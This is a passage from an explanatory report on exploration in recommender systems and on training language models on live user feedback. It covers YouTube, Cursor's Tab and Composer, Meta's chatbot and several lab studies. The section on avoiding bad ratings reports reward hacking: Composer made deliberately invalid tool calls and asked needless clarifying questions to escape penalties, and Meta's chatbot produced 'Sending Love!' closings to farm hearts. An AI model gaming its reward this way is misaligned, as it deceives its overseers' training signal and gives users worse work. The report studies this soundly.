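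Exploration lowered engagement per exploring user more when fewer users explored. In another experiment, 1% or 2% of the traffic was used to explore new videos, and the rest received the best ones found. The table gives the changes in engagement relative to YouTube without Online Matching. The last column weights each change by its share of the traffic.

| Exploring traffic | Change with exploration | Change for the rest | Overall change |
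|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16% | +0.08% | +0.08% |
| 2%, with more videos | −0.19% | +0.15% | +0.14% |

The loss per user was smaller with 6% of the traffic because the system found good videos faster. A small pilot can therefore overstate the loss from exploration at full scale. Slow learning also increases the loss. A 20-minute delay before the system used new results reduced the total reward from explored videos by 12%.

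This experiment measured the losses and the benefits from exploration in different groups, so gains for the rest of the users couldn't hide losses for the explorers. But the control group had no Online Matching at all, so some of the gain may have come from having an extra source of recent videos, whether or not the system explored. A control group with the same source but no exploration would have separated the two effects.

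### A sleep reminder as accidental exploration

A platform can also explore without meaning to. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. It promoted them to a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user after showing them one.

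The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, those in the treatment group used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall during that week. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, while the effect on total use faded after about six weeks. The promotion changed at most about 0.25% of a user's daily recommendations.

Luo and colleagues interpret the campaign as forced exploration. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it didn't collect the data that would have corrected the estimate. The reminders produced that data, and the recommender then changed what it showed. After the campaign, recommendations did shift towards categories that tend to appear alongside celebrity videos. Use of live streams, which the campaign didn't promote, stayed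 the same.

The experiment shows convincingly that the campaign increased use, but why it did is less certain. In the following weeks, the share of games in users' recommendations rose by 3.9%, while that of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. If the recommender had mainly corrected its estimate for celebrity videos, their share should have risen more. People who stay up later may also watch different things, which would change their recommendations even if the recommender had made no earlier error. Luo and colleagues report that the share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but those differences aren't statistically significant.

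They also note that the platform trained its recommender on both groups' data, which probably moved the control group's recommendations in the same direction, so they consider their estimates lower bounds. The campaign succeeded by the usual measure of engagement but kept people awake, which shows why a test of exploration needs a suitable measure of success.

### A test plan

A company can test exploration by keeping the logs separate and measuring the cost and the benefit independently.

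1. **Choose the rules and the outcome.** Compare a greedy system with uniform and non-uniform exploration, and set the two exploring rules to the same effective exploration rate. Choose an outcome that reflects what the company wants for its users, such as successful payments or long-term satisfaction.
2. **Create several groups for each rule.** Five groups per rule, each with its own log and model, show how much the results vary by chance between training runs. All the groups start with the same model. With five groups per rule, a difference between two rules has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between groups to be significant at the 5% level.
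3. **Check for false positives.** Run the same rule in all the groups for at least one generation. If the analysis finds a difference far more than 5% of the time, it is underestimating the variation.
4. **Include something to discover.** Add new actions during the test, or run it when the company is about to introduce some. If a greedy system already ranks every action correctly and nothing changes, exploration has nothing to offer. If the actions are videos or products that need an audience, split them between the groups in the same proportions as the users.
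5. **Measure the cost.** In each exploring group, let a random part of the traffic use the group's model without exploration, and leave those results out of the training data. The difference between this part and the rest of the group is the cost of exploring.
6. **Measure the benefit.** Compare the same non-exploring traffic with equivalent traffic in the greedy groups. Since neither explores, any lasting difference comes from the data that trained the models.
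7. **Run it for several generations.** Keep the usual retraining schedule, and continue for months if the outcome is user satisfaction. Exploration costs something from the first day, while its benefit starts only after retraining.
8. **Compare the totals.** If a share s of all traffic will explore at an average cost c, and the resulting model improves every decision by b on average, exploration pays when b is greater than s × c. With 10% of the traffic exploring at a cost of 0.42 percentage points, the model has to improve the overall success rate by more than 0.042 points. The test groups need about as many exploratory rows per action as the full system would collect, or the estimate of b will be wrong.

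## Training language models on their users' reactions

A language model's action is a text that it composes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a payment system picks from a handful of actions and a video site from a finite catalogue. Otherwise the loop is the same. The context is the user's question or code, the reward is the user's reaction, and engineers train the next version on reactions to the current one. Usually only one answer per prompt gets a reaction, so the feedback is again partial.

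### Exploring among texts

Uniform exploration is useless here. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Exploration comes from three other sources:

- The system draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, which amounts to softmax exploration one token at a time.
- It can generate several candidate answers and choose which of them to show.
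- The company can split its traffic between model versions that write differently.

Random sampling makes the effective exploration rate almost meaningless. If the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, a model will pick it at every step of a 100-token answer only about 0.003% of the time. Nearly every answer then counts as exploration, but most of the differences are in wording, and the next model learns little from them.

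### Cursor's code suggestions

The most detailed public accounts of this loop in a live product come from Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX renamed Grok Build in late 2026 (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

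They illustrate the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible later edits elsewhere in the code.

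Showing no suggestion creates selective labels, much as refusing a loan does, because no one observes how the user would have reacted. Suppose users would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, but the model shows it on only 1% of a million suitable requests. The 10,000 suggestions shown have an average reward of 0.15, which is enough to push the model towards showing more. If the model never showed this kind of suggestion, training could not correct the mistake of withholding it.

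The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models handled similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so almost all of the improvement came from making fewer unwanted suggestions. The figures can't show how many of the withheld suggestions users would have liked.

### A new agent every five hours

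Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands on request. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for regressions before deployment. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the cycle takes about five hours. They report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

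| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor published no sample sizes or confidence intervals with these figures. It also didn't say whether the training data included sessions from both groups, an overlap that could cause shared-data interference. The results are evidence that training on live reactions can improve an agent, but they don't show how much of the improvement depended on exploration.

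The haste has a mathematical reason. Both systems use policy gradients, which change the model in the direction

E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)],

where s is the state of the code, a the model's action, R the reward and π(a|s) the probability of that action. Actions with positive rewards become more likely, and actions with negative rewards less likely. The average must be over actions drawn from the model being updated. After one update, the existing log comes from the previous model and no longer fits the formula. For Tab, deploying a new version and collecting fresh data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

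Propensity weighting could in principle correct for the difference, since the system knows the probability of every text it generates. But the weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the new model gives each token a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.90, a 100-token text has a weight of about 9, and a 1,000-token text about 3.5 billion. Fresh data keep the weights close to 1. Jackson and colleagues add that the rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and that old data make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

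Some independent evidence supports frequent updating. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, updating the model daily on users' clicks consistently raised the click-through rate.

Fresh data, however, contain only the kinds of answer the current model still gives, so users can't react to kinds it has stopped giving. The same data can also be used to train later models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes one such model, built with SpaceXAI, that was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Gaps in what earlier agents tried could therefore affect a model of a different size and purpose.

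### Avoiding bad ratings instead of doing better work

Composer twice learned to avoid negative rewards without improving its work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

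Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken tool call is discarded and has no effect on training. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of its reward depended on its edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the agent no incentive to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed and changed the reward.

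In both cases the model influenced which outcomes the log recorded. A lender's model also does this when it refuses applicants, but Composer's training favoured behaviour that kept outcomes out of the log. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because real users complain. Complaints help only if they affect the reward, and Cursor's original pipeline discarded the broken calls.

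In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They used its predictions as one of three rewards for training the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety, and then randomly assigned users to three versions of it. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one.

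Each version received at least a million prompts, but a million prompts yield only about 1,000 Love reactions. If reactions are independent, the smaller gain is about two standard errors and the larger one about six. The training also lowered the scores for helpfulness and safety. Too much of it made the chatbot produce repetitive closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which exploited users' habit of leaving hearts at the end of friendly conversations.

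Users did not see most of the exploration in Meta's system. During training, the model wrote four candidate answers per prompt and learned from the one that the prediction model scored highest. This takes few resources and spares users the bad candidates. However, it relies on predictions for answers that nobody has seen, which is where a model trained on logged reactions is least reliable.

### Learning from the user's own correction

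Code completion partly avoids the problem of having only one reaction per prompt. If a programmer rejects a suggestion and writes something else, the finished code shows what the model should have suggested. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such finished code at Tencent, where more than 10,000 people a day used the company's coding assistant. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months.

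This method can teach the model an answer it would never have tried, so it depends much less on exploration. But it works only where users complete the task themselves, and a programmer who accepts a mediocre suggestion may leave it in the finished code. The five-month figure also compares different periods, and the team kept improving its data selection during that time, so it isn't a controlled estimate.

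Teaching the model when to suggest nothing was a problem here too. That is often the right choice, but training on too many empty examples made the model suggest code too rarely. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture was one empty example for every ten with code.

### When user feedback makes a model worse

The rest of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which software stands in for users or judges. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied whether a small language model can keep improving from feedback over weeks or months. The model had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted and on recent examples from earlier nights. The study covered 127 runs, the longest lasting a simulated year.

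In most runs, the model's task was to buy a suitable product from a simulated shop. It started with a score of about 13 out of 100 on held-out tasks. The table shows scores after 14 days, usually averaged over five runs. "Plain" users reacted directly to the result, while "realistic" users were sometimes vague or polite about failures.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
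|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The user's explicit verdict, never misread | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model's judgement, after hearing the user | Plain | 23.1 |
| No learning | Plain | 14.2 |
| A separate model reading the user's reaction, second version | Realistic | 22.5 |
| The same, third version | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models trained on their own judgments improved for about a week and then declined. In year-long runs where the model also received the user's reactions, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A run that used true outcomes ended the year at 61.

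The separate model's second version mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three failed attempts on the first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from had failed. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the true outcome decided which attempts to learn from. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline.

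Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate model, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less.

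Feedback was even less reliable when users couldn't check the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, and many sincerely thanked it when it had failed. About 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

Even correct lessons seemed to narrow the model's abilities. When the true outcome determined which lessons the model learned from, about three quarters of them came from airline tasks, where it already succeeded most often. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on those tasks but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. Each average comes from only three runs, and the change on retail tasks is within the noise.

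The shopping results may not carry over to harder skills, because the model mainly learned to complete a purchase. It did so on 19% of test tasks at the start and 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes. Kongsilp also designed the simulated shoppers. Every run used the same sampling temperature, so the study doesn't compare exploration rules.

### How training reduces variety

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers when the rewards are accurate. It usually maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, derive the best policy for an extended version of this objective. Without their extension it becomes

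π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r the reward of answer y to prompt x. This is softmax with β as the temperature, except that it starts from the original probabilities. An answer that is almost as good as the best can therefore become much rarer, as B did in the running example at a low temperature.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of diversity in two open models and tested a remedy called Darling. They counted how many answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, and used another language model to compare the quality of the answers with that of a standard reference.

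| Training | Different answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Different answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Darling generates eight answers to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. It then multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose there were only four answers, all jokes with a reward of 0.9, and two relied on the same pun. Those two would each get 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, while the others would keep 0.9. A poor answer gains little from being unusual, because the product can't exceed its low quality reward.

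The effect of rewarding variety depends on how variety is measured. When Chen and colleagues asked for travel recommendations, a model trained only for quality tended to name the same city repeatedly. Rewarding the average distance between answers produced mostly two cities, because two widely separated clusters already score well. Rewarding their own measure, which falls towards zero when answers repeat each other, produced the widest range.

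When a model's answers become less varied, the next model can learn less from users. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages and users react to 0.1% of them. A style used in 1% of the messages gets about ten reactions. If training reduces its share to 0.1%, it gets about one, which is too few to show whether users like it. Darling should help to prevent this, but the experiment used automated judges and did not test repeated retraining on users' reactions.

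### Comparing exploration rules for texts

The closest laboratory comparison is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and a larger model trained on real human feedback simulated a person choosing between them. The researchers compared four ways of collecting the choices:

1. Take all the answers from the starting model, then train once.
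2. Retrain after every 25,600 prompts and take new answers from the latest version.
3. Update after every 64 prompts. For each prompt, generate 16 answers and show two at random.
4. Update just as often, but use a model of the uncertainty in the rewards to decide which answers to show.

The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the first achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction came from fresher data, better exploration, and a change to the training formula that kept frequent updates stable, all acting together. The simulated person always gave a verdict, whereas most chatbot users give none.

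Choosing a pair of answers for a user to compare is harder than choosing a single uncertain answer. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the user's choice reveals only the difference between the two answers' rewards, so that difference must be uncertain in a way that matters for improving the model. Comparing two nearly identical answers provides almost no information, even if the quality of both is unknown.

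No public study appears to have compared exploration rules in a live text product. The tests at Cursor, Meta and Taobao compared models or updating schedules, and none reports how a different sampling temperature or way of choosing candidates affects the next model. A company could measure this effect with the two-generation design that Vangara and Egg used for payments.
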